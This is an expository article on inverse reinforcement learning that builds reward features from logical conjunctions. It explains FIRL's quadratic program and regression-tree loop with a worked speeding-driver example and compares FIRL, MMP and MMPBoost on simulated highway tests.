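# Building reward features from logical conjunctions in inverse reinforcement learning

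## Why a weighted sum of simple indicators can misstate a reward

Inverse reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning that infers an agent's goals from a record of its behaviour. Given an hour of skilled driving, for instance, it looks for a reward function, a rule that gives every situation a score, that would explain the driving. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from the reward function and looks for behaviour that collects a high total score. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the inverse problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), intending it to be used for teaching machines skills by example and for finding out what reward a natural system is maximising.

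In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) pointed out that blindly repeating a recorded route would not work on a highway, because the traffic is different each time. This is why someone who already has a record of a driver's actions would still want the reward. Abbeel and Ng could both drive competently, but they doubted that they could write the reward down by hand, stating exactly how a good driver trades off speed, following distance, choice of lane and distance from the kerb.

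In most inverse reinforcement learning methods, a person supplies a list of features, which are measurable properties of a situation, and the algorithm finds a weight for each one. The reward is the weighted sum of the features. Since 2010, a small family of methods has required less from the person, who lists only simple yes/no indicators, here called component features. The algorithm joins these into conjunctions, which are logical ANDs such as "fast AND near a police car". Without conjunctions, a weighted sum of the indicators can misstate the reward of, for example, a driver who speeds except when police are nearby.

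### The inverse problem and the linear reward

The usual setting is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward function r, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. Its value from a starting state s₀ is the expected sum r(s₀) + γr(s₁) + γ²r(s₂) + …, and an optimal policy has the highest possible value from every state. In the inverse problem, r is unknown, and we have demonstrations instead, which are recorded sequences of an expert's states and actions. The task is to find a reward under which the expert's policy is optimal or close to it.

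Many different rewards can explain the same behaviour. As *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) notes, a reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour, since it makes every policy equally good. Doubling a reward also does not change which policies are best. Nor does assigning an arbitrary number h(s) to each state and adding γh(next state) − h(current state) to the reward, where γ is the discount factor. Along any path, the discounted additions cancel except for a term for the starting state, which no later action can affect. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) presents a theorem about an expert who chooses partly at random, with better actions exponentially more likely. If the transition probabilities and discount factor are fixed, the expert's behaviour determines the reward up to exactly such a state-dependent term. Researchers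 call the set of all rewards that fit an expert the feasible set, as *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) does.

The demonstrations don't narrow the feasible set enough on their own, so the reward is usually assumed to be a weighted sum of features. This is written r = Φw, where Φ is a table with one row per state and one column per feature, and w is a list of weights. A grid of 32 by 32 cells has 1,024 states and so 1,024 unknown rewards, but with ten features it has only ten unknown weights. However, choosing the features means making an assumption about what the expert could care about.

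Abbeel and Ng's guarantee depends on the true reward being a weighted sum of the listed features. The value of a policy then equals w · μ, where w is the vector of weights and μ, the feature expectations, lists the expected discounted total of each feature under that policy. If a learner's feature expectations lie within ε of the expert's, and the absolute values of the true weights add up to no more than 1, the learner's value must be within ε of the expert's. This holds even when the weights are unknown, and Abbeel and Ng say that their algorithm may never recover them. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise explains that matching these totals is enough to imitate the expert but not to identify the reward.

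People do not reliably choose good features. In *Automated Feature Selection for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Baimukashev, Alcan and Kyrki (2024) call the choice of features "a central open challenge" and report picking features by hand for three standard control tasks. For the task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, people who knew the domain chose the features through several rounds of trial and error. The resulting policy scored 92.86 on average, compared with 500 for a policy trained on the true reward.

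### A driver who speeds when no police are near

Suppose a driver's reward depends on two component features: whether the car is going fast, and whether police are near. Driving slowly earns 0 in either case. Driving fast earns +1 with no police near and −2 with police near. The obvious linear model has a constant and one weight for each indicator. Giving the four situations equal importance and minimising the squared error produces this fit:

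| Situation | True reward | Best linear fit | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow, no police | 0 | 0.75 | +0.75 |
| Slow, police near | 0 | −0.75 | −0.75 |
| Fast, no police | +1 | 0.25 | −0.75 |
| Fast, police near | −2 | −1.25 | +0.75 |

Each weight is the difference between two averages. The true reward averages 0 over the two slow situations and −0.5 over the two fast ones, so speed gets a weight of −0.5. It averages 0.5 without police and −1 with police, so police get a weight of −1.5. A constant of 0.75 makes the mean of the fitted reward match the true mean. Without police, the fitted reward is higher for slow driving than for fast driving, which is the reverse of what the driver wants.

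Speed has a single weight in the model, so moving from slow to fast changes the modelled reward by the same amount whether or not police are near. The true change is +1 when police are absent and −2 when they are near, and no single weight can have both signs. A different fitting method would only change which error results. If police are near in a fraction p of situations, independently of speed, the least-squares weight on speed is 1 − 3p. When p is 0.1, the weight is +0.7, and the model assigns a higher reward to speeding everywhere, even near police.

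An inverse reinforcement learning algorithm never observes these four rewards, so least squares is only a stand-in for what it really does, but the same problem arises when the algorithm works from behaviour. Suppose police are near at each step with probability one half, whatever the driver does. Driver A speeds when the road is empty and slows down near police, while driver B does the opposite. Both drive fast half the time and are near police half the time, so their feature expectations are identical, and an algorithm that matches feature expectations would count B as a perfect imitation of A. Under the true reward, however, A earns 0.5 per step on average and B loses 1.

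Abbeel and Ng considered rewards that fall slightly outside the span of the features. They showed that the learner's shortfall is then at most proportional to the largest error in the best linear approximation. For the speeding driver, that error cannot go below 0.75, a quarter of the distance between the best and worst rewards. B's shortfall of 1.5 per step is twice that, the most an error of that size allows. The bound holds, but it can still allow a large shortfall when the linear approximation misses an interaction between two features.

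Rewards of this shape also appear in the standard tests. In *Bayesian Nonparametric Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2013), Choi and Kim simulated a highway driver who goes as fast as possible but avoids the two highest of four speeds within a distance of 2 from a police vehicle. They also used objectworld, a grid scattered with coloured objects, where the reward is +1 in cells closer than 3 to an object of the first colour and closer than 2 to one of the second, −2 in cells that meet only the first condition, and 0 elsewhere. These are the same values as in the speeding driver example, with "near the first colour" replacing "fast" and "not near the second colour" replacing "police near".

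### What conjunctions add

Adding one column to the table Φ fixes this. The new feature equals 1 when the car is fast AND police are near, and 0 otherwise. The true reward is then exactly 1 × (fast) − 3 × (fast AND police near), with no constant and no separate weight for police. The new feature also distinguishes the two drivers, because A is never fast near police and B is half the time.

One can also write the same reward as +1 for (fast AND NOT police near) and −2 for (fast AND police near), which is probably how most people would put it in words. Both versions give the same number in every situation, so no demonstration could be evidence for one over the other. This makes it hard to read the learned formula as the expert's reasons.

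A weighted sum of conjunctions can represent any reward that depends only on the component features. With M yes/no indicators, there are 2^M possible combinations of values. For each combination, a conjunction of all M indicators, with the "no" indicators negated, is true only for that combination. Weighting each conjunction by the reward for its combination and adding all 2^M terms reproduces the reward exactly. Negation is optional because NOT police equals 1 minus police, so multiplying out the negated terms leaves only conjunctions of plain indicators and a constant.

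This result covers only the indicators on the list, so it is weaker than it may sound. Choi and Kim call it "a small assumption" that a domain expert supplies every indicator that could affect the reward. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* is more pessimistic, arguing that features inevitably miss factors the expert cared about. If nobody recorded where the police were, no conjunction of the remaining indicators can replace that information, except by chance. Still, listing things that might matter is easier than working out in advance how they combine.

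### Too many conjunctions to try them all

Each indicator can appear in a conjunction as it is, appear negated, or be left out, so M indicators give 3^M possible conjunctions. This count includes the empty conjunction, which is always true and serves as the constant. The speeding driver example has nine conjunctions, and two of them are enough. Choi and Kim's highway has 31 indicators, and so about 6 × 10^14 conjunctions: four indicators for speed, three for lane, and 24 for whether the nearest vehicle of each of four types is within each of six distances. Their objectworld with 32 distance thresholds for each of four colours has 128 indicators and about 10^61 conjunctions.

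These totals somewhat overstate the variety. A car has one speed and one lane at a time, and a vehicle within distance 2 is also within distance 3, so many conjunctions pick out the same states and many pick out none. The highway indicators can therefore produce at most 4 × 3 × 7^4 = 28,812 different combinations of values. A computer can handle that many columns, but the demonstration in this test lasted 200 time steps, so at most 200 of the combinations could appear in it. What the driver avoided gives some information about the rest, but not enough to determine thousands of separate weights. A method that assigned them all freely would again have close to one unknown reward per state.

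Another option is to allow only short conjunctions. The 31 highway indicators form 1,860 conjunctions of exactly two indicators and 35,960 of exactly three, and a linear method could take all of these as features. But capping the length adds an assumption about the expert, and most of these features would be distractors, meaning they play no part in the true reward. The practical problem is to find the few conjunctions that matter. *Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Popović and Koltun, 2010) introduced FIRL, which finds them by growing a tree of yes/no tests. Choi and Kim's BNP-FIRL instead places a probability distribution over possible conjunctions and samples from it.

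### Scoring a learned reward

Comparing a learned reward with the true one number by number would be misleading, since two rewards can differ everywhere and still lead to the same behaviour. The standard score compares their consequences. To compute the expected value difference, one finds the policy that is optimal for the learned reward, measures its value under the true reward, and subtracts this from the value of the truly optimal policy. Choi and Kim average the result over all starting states:

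EVD = (1/|S|) Σₛ [v*(s) − v^π(s)]

Here |S| is the number of states, v* is the value of the best policy, and π is the policy optimal for the learned reward. The values of both policies are calculated using the true reward. A score of 0 means that π has the same value as the best policy.

In the speeding example, suppose a road either always or never has police nearby, the driver chooses a speed at each step, and γ is 0.9, so a reward of 1 at every step adds up to 10. The linear fit in the table leads to slow driving everywhere, which loses 10 on the empty road and nothing on the policed one. Averaged over the two roads, the expected value difference is 5. A fit with a positive weight on speed leads to fast driving everywhere, which loses nothing on the empty road and 20 on the policed one, for an expected value difference of 10. This measure grows with the size of the rewards and with the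 discount factor, so results from differently built tests are hard to compare. Calculating it also requires the true reward, so it can only be used in experiments where the researchers wrote the reward themselves. For real taxi drivers, Choi and Kim had to measure how well the learned reward predicted turns and routes instead.

A low score on the map that produced the demonstrations is weak evidence that the features are right. If the demonstrations come from a road without police, a reward of +1 for speed alone scores a perfect 0 there but fails once a patrol car appears. Researchers therefore also test the learned reward, without retraining, on transfer environments, which are new maps with the same kinds of component features. In *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes* (2011), Levine, Popović and Koltun tested each learned reward on four new random environments,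 reasoning that an algorithm that expresses the reward in the wrong features may do well where it trained but should do badly elsewhere. Choi and Kim tested each learned reward on ten such environments.

Whether a reward can transfer to a new map depends on what its features refer to. In one of Abbeel and Ng's experiments, the features recorded which of 64 regions of a grid the agent occupied. The true reward was exactly linear in those 64 indicators, so the linear assumption was correct, but a weight learned for region 12 is no use on a grid where the rewarding places are elsewhere. A feature such as "within 2 cells of a police car" can be applied to any map with police cars. For this reason, Levine and colleagues in 2010 presented constructed features, the conjunctions that an algorithm builds and weights, as a way to transfer a reward to any new environment where the component features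 are well defined.

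## 2010: Growing reward features with a regression tree

FIRL starts with no reward features and builds them where the demonstrations require them. Levine and colleagues point out that one can compute a full policy from the reward it returns, with one fixed action for every state, including the many that the expert never reached.

The inputs are the decision process without its reward, the demonstrations, and the component features, which each assign an integer to every state. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) describes these integers as hand-engineered, so a person still has to decide what to measure. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes the component features as binary. The difference is small, because comparing an integer, such as a distance in cells, with a series of thresholds turns it into yes/no indicators. The examples below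 use only yes/no indicators.

FIRL starts with neither the reward nor the right features, and each would be easier to find given the other, so it alternates between two steps. The optimization step looks for a reward function, with a separate value for each state, that explains the demonstrations and is as close as possible to one the current features can express. The fitting step then fits a regression tree to that reward function, and the tree's leaves replace the old features.

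### The quadratic program

The optimization step needs a mathematical statement of what it means for a reward to explain behaviour. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, derives the condition that Ng and Russell used. An action is optimal if the reward now plus the discounted expected value of the next state is at least as large as for any other action. When the reward depends only on the current state, it is the same for every action and drops out. What remains is a comparison of next states:

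Σ P(s′|s, a\*) V(s′) ≥ Σ P(s′|s, a) V(s′) for every action a

Here a\* is the expert's action in state s, P(s′|s, a) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′, and V is the value of the expert's policy. If we know the whole policy, V is a linear function of the reward, and these comparisons are linear inequalities that a standard solver can handle. But demonstrations rarely give us the whole policy. In a state the expert never visited, we don't know what the expert would have done, so we can't compute V there from the reward alone. A program can instead treat the values as unknowns, alongside the rewards.

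Levine and colleagues use a quadratic program, which minimises a sum of squares under linear constraints. The constraints keep the reward consistent with the demonstrations, and the objective penalises the difference between the reward and its projection onto the current features. For a reward that depends only on the state, such a program can take the following form, with variables r(s) and V(s) for every state s.

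Minimise Σₛ [r(s) − r̄(s)]², subject to:

- V(s) = r(s) + γ Σ P(s′|s, a) V(s′), for each demonstrated pair of a state s and an action a
- V(s) ≥ r(s) + γ Σ P(s′|s, a) V(s′) + ε, for each other action a in a demonstrated state s
- V(s) ≥ r(s) + γ Σ P(s′|s, a) V(s′), for every action a in a state s that no demonstration visits

The term r̄(s) is the projection, the closest reward to r that the features can express. The features are the leaves of a tree, so each state belongs to exactly one leaf, and r̄(s) is the average of r over that leaf. The objective therefore adds up how much r varies within each leaf. The first round has no features, so the projection is zero everywhere and the program finds the consistent reward with the smallest sum of squares.

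The margin ε is a small positive number. Without it, a reward of zero everywhere would satisfy every constraint and give the best possible objective value, zero, so the algorithm would have no basis for building features. The size of ε hardly matters, because doubling it only doubles the rewards and values that solve the program.

In an unvisited state, the true optimal value is the largest of a set of expressions, one for each action. Requiring V to equal that maximum would make the problem non-convex and therefore much harder to solve. The constraints stay linear if V only has to be at least as large as each expression, but V can then exceed the true optimal value.

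This relaxation is harmless if every state that a demonstrated action can lead to also appears in the demonstrations. Together, the equality constraints then make V equal to the expert's expected return on the demonstrated states. The inequalities keep V from falling below the optimal value anywhere. Since the expert's return cannot exceed the optimal value, V must equal it on these states, and the demonstrated actions are optimal. This argument can fail if chance can take the expert to an unvisited state, or if a recording ends at a state not visited elsewhere. The solver may set V too high there, and so give the expert's action a higher value than any policy could achieve.

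The constraints also cannot accommodate an expert who makes mistakes. Suppose a driver on an empty road speeds up when slow and slows down when fast. Speeding up requires the value of being fast to exceed the value of being slow by a margin, and slowing down requires the reverse, so no reward satisfies both constraints. A year later, the same researchers' Gaussian-process method, GPIRL, handled such mistakes by modelling the expert's choices as partly random.

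### Why the reward has to leave the span of the features

As Levine and colleagues explain, earlier methods generally kept the reward inside the span of the supplied features (the set of all their weighted sums) and reduced the mismatch with the demonstrations as far as those features allowed. FIRL instead requires the reward to be consistent with the demonstrations and minimises its distance from the span. When the reward was confined to the span, a poor match with the behaviour could reveal that the features were inadequate, but it gave little indication of which feature to change. Allowing the reward to leave the span shows where the features are inadequate.

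We can work this out by hand for the driver who speeds except near police. As before, one road never has police nearby and another always does, and at each step the driver chooses the speed for the next step. The two roads and two speeds give four states. In one demonstration, the driver starts slow on the road without police, speeds up and stays fast. In the other, the driver starts fast on the policed road, slows down and stays slow. Let γ and ε both be 0.9.

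On the empty road the driver chooses "fast" from either state, so the two states have the same future and their values differ only by their immediate rewards. The choice takes effect one step later, so the constraint is 0.9 × [r(fast) − r(slow)] ≥ 0.9, which means the reward for fast driving must be at least 1 higher than the reward for slow driving. On the policed road, by the same reasoning, the reward for slow driving must be at least 1 higher.

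Now suppose an earlier round has left three features: "fast AND NOT police near", "slow AND NOT police near", and "police near". The two features for the empty road can express the required difference in reward, so the deviation there is zero. The single feature for the policed road gives fast and slow driving the same reward, which is inconsistent with the demonstrations. The consistent solution with the smallest deviation puts slow driving 0.5 above that feature's average and fast driving 0.5 below it. All of the error is inside "police near", so that feature needs another split.

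The program does this for every state at once, whereas MMPBoost, an earlier method, creates new features by comparing only the expert's path with the best path under the current reward. Levine and colleagues argue that covering the whole state space lets FIRL account for a feature's effects everywhere, but they offer this as an intuition and leave a theoretical comparison to future work.

### How a reward becomes a tree

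A regression tree predicts a number by applying a series of tests. All the states start at the root, where a test on one component feature divides them into two groups. Further tests may divide these groups again. A group that is not divided further is a leaf, and for each state in a leaf, the tree predicts the average reward of the states in that leaf.

The path to a leaf is a conjunction of test results. If the path takes the "yes" branch at "fast?" and the "no" branch at "police near?", the leaf's feature is "fast AND NOT police near". A component feature that no test on the path uses does not appear in the conjunction, which is how FIRL leaves out distractors.

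No practical method can compare all possible trees, so regression-tree algorithms usually work greedily, choosing the test that helps most at each step and not reconsidering it later. *Approaches when Complete Enumeration is Practically Impossible* describes the usual procedure, which is to find the split that makes the two resulting groups most homogeneous, then repeat this within each group until the groups are small or some criterion is met. Each later split applies only within its own branch, so it represents an interaction with the tests above it. For example, a speed test that appears only under "police near" applies only when police are near.

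The speeding driver's true rewards (0 for slow, +1 for fast, −2 for fast near police) show how greedy growth can go wrong. If the four situations have equal weight and error is the sum of squared differences from each group's average, putting all four in one group gives an average of −0.25 and an error of 4.75.

| First test | Averages of the two groups | Error after the test | Leaves in the finished tree |
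|---|---|---|---|
| Police near? | 0.5 without police, −1 with police | 2.5 | 4 |
| Fast? | 0 when slow, −0.5 when fast | 4.5 | 3 |

A greedy tree tests for police first, because that test removes almost half of the error while the speed test removes very little. Both resulting groups still mix fast and slow driving, so each needs a speed test, and the tree ends with four leaves. Starting with speed would have put the two slow situations in one leaf, since both earn 0. Only the fast situations would then need a police test, for a total of three leaves. The four-leaf tree predicts the rewards just as accurately, but it has one redundant feature because it separates slow driving near police from slow driving elsewhere.

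The order of the tests also depends on how common each situation is, which is unrelated to the driver's preferences. If police are near in fewer than about 7% of cases, and speed is independent of whether police are near, the speed test reduces the error more than the police test does, and the greedy tree has three leaves.

As in this illustration, FIRL's tree tests component features, its leaves become conjunctions, and the tree is fitted to a reward defined for each state. Choosing splits by squared error is standard for regression trees, not particular to FIRL. The illustration uses the true rewards, but FIRL doesn't have them, so it fits the tree to the output of the quadratic program, which can look quite different. FIRL also doesn't keep splitting until the tree reproduces every reward exactly.

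Because its leaves never overlap, a tree can also need many of them for a reward that is simple to write in another form. Suppose five independent indicators contribute 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 to the reward. A weighted sum needs only five weights, but a tree needs 32 leaves to reproduce the reward exactly, because all 32 combinations of the indicators have different totals. BNP-FIRL avoids this problem by letting its conjunctions overlap.

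### Deciding when a leaf is fine enough

*A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes FIRL as building a minimal regression tree whose features make the reward consistent with the behaviour. A tree with one leaf for every combination of indicators would fit almost anything and tell us little about what the expert cares about. To keep the tree small, the algorithm tests each node by replacing the rewards of all its states with their average and computing the optimal policy again. According to Levine and colleagues, the node becomes a leaf if that policy still agrees with the demonstrations. Otherwise, the node needs another split.

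FIRL can turn a node into a leaf even when its rewards are very different, provided that averaging them doesn't change what the expert would do. It may also have to split a node whose rewards are nearly equal, if the small difference between them made the expert turn left instead of right. *Neuroevolution-Based Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) leaves out this unusual rule when it summarises this part of FIRL as selecting a sub-tree "without significant loss in regression fitness", which would also describe an ordinary pruned tree.

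In the first round of the two-road example, the program looks for the smallest rewards that satisfy the two constraints. These are +0.5 for the speed the driver prefers on each road and −0.5 for the other speed. Suppose the tree tests speed first. The slow states have rewards of −0.5 on the empty road and +0.5 on the policed one, which are about as far apart as any in the example and average 0. If slow driving gets a reward of 0 on both roads, the driver still does better going fast on the empty road (0.5 against 0) and slow on the policed one (0 against −0.5). The rule therefore makes the slow states a single leaf.

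The average reward of the fast states is also 0, so assigning that average to all of them would make the reward zero everywhere and leave no reason to prefer either speed. The tree therefore splits them with a police test, which creates its second and third leaves.

| Situation | Driver's next choice | Reward from the first program | Reward after fitting the tree | One solution of the second program |
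|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow, no police | Fast | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Fast, no police | Fast | +0.5 | +0.5 | +1 |
| Slow, police near | Slow | +0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Fast, police near | Slow | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |

The calculation keeps the slow states at their new average while testing the fast ones. If we instead tested each group against the original rewards, both would pass. For example, averaging only the fast states gives fast a reward of 0, against −0.5 for slow on the empty road and +0.5 for slow on the policed one, so the driver's choices stay the same. The tree would then have two leaves, "fast" and "slow", each with a reward of 0, which would give the driver no reason to prefer either speed on either road.

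The tree also depends on the order in which the algorithm examines the nodes. If it had started with the fast states, they would have formed the single leaf, and the police test would have divided the slow states instead. The constructed features would then be "slow AND police near", with a positive weight, and "slow AND NOT police near", with a negative one. The first tree describes a driver who likes speeding when it is safe, while this one describes a driver who likes going slowly when police are around. Both trees reproduce the driver's behaviour on both roads, so the two demonstrations don't favour either description.

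### Refining, merging and ending the loop

The tree's leaves become the features for the next program, and the reward it produces is used to grow a new tree. Levine and colleagues describe this loop as correcting features that are too coarse or too fine. If a leaf is too coarse, the constraints force states inside it to have different rewards, and the next tree splits it. If several leaves have similar rewards, the next tree can cover their states with one leaf. Because the tree is regrown each round without splits it no longer needs, a badly chosen test doesn't have to carry over into the next round.

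With the three features from the table, the second program can satisfy its constraints with a reward in their span. A reward of +1 for fast driving without police, 0 for slow driving and −1 for fast driving near police gives an objective of zero. The averaging had cut the driver's preference on each road from 1 to 0.5, and the new solution restores it to 1. The features can now express a reward that explains everything in the demonstrations, so there is nothing left to correct in further rounds.

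The true penalty for speeding near police, −2, would satisfy the constraints just as well as −1, because neither demonstration made the driver weigh that penalty against the reward for driving fast on an open road. A demonstration in which the driver had to choose a speed with a 40% chance of meeting police would be more informative. If the penalty is −x, driving fast is then worth 0.6 − 0.4x per step, which is positive only if x is below 1.5. Seeing the driver slow down would therefore rule out a penalty of −1.

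FIRL is designed to find a small tree, but the pressure to merge situations is weaker than the pressure to split them, so a round can end with adequate features without finding the smallest tree. Suppose the tree had tested police first. Averaging fast and slow driving on either road removes the driver's preference there, so both groups need a speed test and the tree ends with four leaves, one per situation. The features can now express any reward over the four states, and every consistent reward scores zero in the next program. The program doesn't favor rewards that are equal in the two slow situations, so whether the next tree merges them depends on which of many equally good solutions the solver returns.

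The loop can also fail to reach zero if the list lacks an indicator that mattered to the expert, because two states with the same values for every component feature always end in the same leaf. A depth limit has a similar effect. A tree with at most d tests on any path has at most 2^d leaves, so a tight limit may prevent it from making fine distinctions.

### When no first test helps

The first program's rewards for the two roads are high when the driver is either fast or near police but not both, a pattern called exclusive-or. The four rewards have an average of 0 and a total squared error of 1. Splitting them by speed leaves +0.5 and −0.5 in each group, so each group's average is still 0 and the total error is still 1. Splitting them by police gives the same result. Neither split reduces the error, although the two indicators together determine the reward completely.

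This differs from the tree fitted to the true rewards, where police was clearly the better first test. In the true rewards, the penalty for speeding near police is twice as large as the reward for speeding elsewhere, and a greedy rule can use that imbalance to choose the first test. The smallest reward that explains the driver's choices has no such imbalance.

A regression tree that stops when no split reduces the error would stop at the root here and return a single constant. FIRL's stopping rule prevents this by requiring a split at the root, because a constant reward cannot reproduce the driver's choices. The rule doesn't specify which test to use, however. If speed and police tie, the tree may have three leaves or four, depending on how the implementation breaks ties.

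Distractors make the problem worse. Suppose we add an indicator for school zones and two more roads that run past schools, one with police and one without. The driver has never used either road, and nothing in the demonstrations requires a nonzero reward there, so the first program gives all four new states a reward of 0. Three possible first tests now tie, and each leaves the error at 1.

If the root tests speed, the tree has the same three leaves as before, and the resulting policy speeds past a school when no police are near. If the root tests for a school zone, all the school states form one leaf with a reward of 0, so the reward is the same at every speed near a school, and every other conjunction includes "NOT school zone". Both trees agree with every recorded action, and the driver may or may not care about schools. A search for the smallest tree would choose the one without the school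 test, but a greedy search can't tell at the root which choice leads to the smaller tree. An indicator that correlates with the reward purely by chance would be chosen over the other tests, not just tie with them.

Exact ties occur only on symmetrical maps. With nine empty roads for each policed one, the fast states are mostly good and the slow states mostly bad. The speed test cuts the total error from 5 to 1.8, while the police test leaves it at 5, so the tree splits on speed first and finishes with three leaves. Real maps are seldom perfectly balanced, so a weak signal is a greater practical danger than an exact tie. A relevant indicator can lose to an irrelevant one that happens to do slightly better at the top of the tree.

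An algorithm could look ahead by scoring each first test together with the best tests that could follow it, rather than alone. This would solve the two-road example. With the 31 indicators from Choi and Kim's highway, it means scoring 31 × 2 × 30 = 1,860 follow-up tests, which is easy. It would not help when three indicators matter only in combination, because every pair of tests then leaves the error unchanged. Looking one step further raises the count to about 108,000, and each additional step multiplies it by more than 50 at first.

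### What a round costs

Most of FIRL's computation depends on the number of states, not the number of possible conjunctions. On a 32 by 32 grid with five actions, the quadratic program above has 1,024 unknown rewards, 1,024 unknown values and 5,120 constraints, one for each state-action pair. Each constraint involves only a state and the few cells that one action can reach, so the program is sparse, which makes it faster to solve. The program is also convex, so a solver cannot get stuck at a solution that is only locally best.

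Growing the tree takes little computation by comparison. At each level, every state belongs to at most one node, so scoring all the candidate tests means looking up each indicator once for each state. With 128 indicators on the same grid, that is about 131,000 lookups per level. The algorithm searches greedily, so it never has to list the possible conjunctions, but the greedy search also makes the failures above hard to avoid completely.

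The stopping rule adds more computation. Each time the algorithm considers turning a node into a leaf, it has to find the optimal policy for a changed reward. A tree with L leaves and two branches at each test has 2L − 1 nodes, so a tree with 20 leaves requires solving 39 planning problems per round. Averaging one node usually changes only part of the reward, so starting each calculation from the previous values can avoid much of this computation.

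FIRL assumes a list of states short enough to go through repeatedly. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* describes FIRL as performing well with discrete states but unsuitable for continuous ones. Dividing a continuous space into cells soon requires a lot of computation. For example, seven joint angles with ten positions each give ten million states, each with its own reward and value in the program.

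## 2010 and 2011: Tests on gridworlds, a highway and imperfect demonstrations

Levine and colleagues designed FIRL for demonstrations from an optimal policy. In 2010 they compared it with earlier methods on a simulated highway, where the driver cares about only a few of the indicators. In 2011 they tested FIRL on a grid and a similar highway, using demonstrations that contained mistakes. Their newer method, GPIRL, did better than FIRL in these tests.

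### The lawful and the outlaw driver

The 2010 highway test had two experts, each of whom likes to drive fast with one exception. The "lawful" driver avoids high speeds in the right lane, and the "outlaw" avoids them near police cars. Either exception is a conjunction of a speed and a place, so a weighted sum of separate indicators cannot express it. Levine and colleagues published these results, in which A&N is Abbeel and Ng's method and MMP is maximum margin planning, a linear method from 2006:

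| Method | Lawful: actions mispredicted | Lawful: feature distance | Lawful: average speed | Outlaw: actions mispredicted | Outlaw: feature distance | Outlaw: average speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.0% | 0.000 | 2.410 | 0.0% | 0.000 | 2.375 |
| FIRL | 22.9% | 0.025 | 2.314 | 24.2% | 0.027 | 2.376 |
| MMPBoost (S) | 24.1% | 0.088 | 2.410 | 24.8% | 0.073 | 2.538 |
| MMPBoost (L) | 25.6% | 0.086 | 1.503 | 25.6% | 0.067 | 1.795 |
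| MMPBoost | 27.2% | 0.113 | 1.068 | 26.7% | 0.090 | 1.056 |
| MMP | 27.0% | 0.111 | 1.068 | 27.2% | 0.096 | 1.056 |
| A&N | 38.6% | 0.202 | 1.054 | 39.3% | 0.164 | 1.055 |
| Random | 42.7% | 0.220 | 1.053 | 41.4% | 0.184 | 1.053 |

The misprediction rate is how often the learned policy chooses a different action from the expert. The feature distance measures how far the learned policy's feature expectations are from the expert's. A policy's feature expectations are its expected discounted totals of each feature.

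FIRL scores best on both measures for both drivers, but the size of its lead depends on the measure. For the lawful driver, it mispredicts slightly fewer actions than MMP (22.9% against 27.0%), while its feature distance is less than a quarter of MMP's (0.025 against 0.111). FIRL's misprediction rate is 54% of the random baseline's and MMP's is 63%, whereas FIRL's feature distance is 11% of the baseline's and MMP's is 50%.

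The two measures differ because misprediction counts every wrong choice equally, regardless of what happens next. Suppose a learned policy agrees with the expert in 98 of every 100 situations on the expert's route, but in the other two it brakes to speed 1 and never speeds up again. Its misprediction rate along that route is only 2%, but after about 50 steps it will probably be driving slowly, and its feature totals will be far from the expert's. Conversely, if the expert changes lane and then speeds up, while the learned policy speeds up and then changes lane, both choices count as mispredictions even though the two cars soon end up doing the same thing.

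Videos of the policies, recorded on a stretch of highway not used for training, show the first kind of error. The MMP car drives a short distance, slows to speed 1 and stays there, which explains its average speed of 1.068. Irrelevant indicators may partly explain this behavior. In the 2011 version of the simulator, which followed the 2010 design, the other traffic moves at speed 1, so the surroundings of a car at that speed never change. If a learned reward gives a little weight to, for example, having a motorcycle just behind in the next lane, the car can keep collecting that reward by finding such a spot and matching the traffic's speed.

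If feature distance covers only the component features, it can miss the errors that conjunctions are meant to fix. It would miss the difference between the earlier drivers A and B, who speed in opposite situations. Average speed can mislead in the same way. The lawful MMPBoost (S) policy has exactly the expert's average speed, 2.410, but the videos show it sometimes speeding in the right lane. Counting how often each policy speeds where the expert would not would have been a more direct test, but the table doesn't include this count.

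### Why MMPBoost fails among distractors

MMP looks for feature weights under which the expert's path scores higher than any other path by a margin. MMPBoost starts with the same linear reward and adds a new feature in each iteration. It finds the best path under a version of the current reward that favours departures from the expert's path. It then trains a classifier to distinguish the states on the path it found from those on the expert's, and uses this classifier as the new feature.

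In this test the classifiers were decision trees of depth 5, so each path through a tree was a conjunction of up to five conditions. MMPBoost could therefore represent "fast AND near a police car". But after eight iterations its results were almost the same as plain MMP's, and slightly worse for the lawful driver.

Levine and colleagues attribute this to the distractors. MMPBoost starts by weighting every supplied feature and can't separate relevant features from irrelevant ones, so the irrelevant ones overwhelm it. Adding more features to this reward doesn't remove the bad weights.

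The classifiers can also pick up distractors by chance, since they learn from only two paths at a time. Suppose each path contains ten states, and an irrelevant indicator is "yes" or "no" at random in each state. The chance that this indicator assigns at least 15 of the 20 states to the correct path, with "yes" indicating either path, is about 4%. With 60 such indicators, the chance that at least one does so is about 92%. Neighbouring states on a real path resemble each other, so 20 states provide fewer than 20 independent observations, which makes chance patterns even more likely.

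The researchers also tried to help MMPBoost by withholding features. They started one version, MMPBoost (S), with only the indicator for speed 1, and another, MMPBoost (L), with only the indicator for the middle lane. Both versions could use other indicators only through a classifier. The researchers chose speed 1 because driving at that speed was the other algorithms' most common mistake, so MMPBoost (S) started with a useful hint.

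Both versions came closer to the expert than ordinary MMPBoost, which supports the explanation about distractors. But they also ran for 16 iterations instead of eight, to make up for starting with fewer features, and the extra iterations may account for some of the improvement. Neither version learned the exceptions that define the two drivers. The outlaw policy from MMPBoost (S) often speeds near police cars. The lawful policy from MMPBoost (L) drives at speed 4 in the right lane, then after some distance slows permanently to speed 1.

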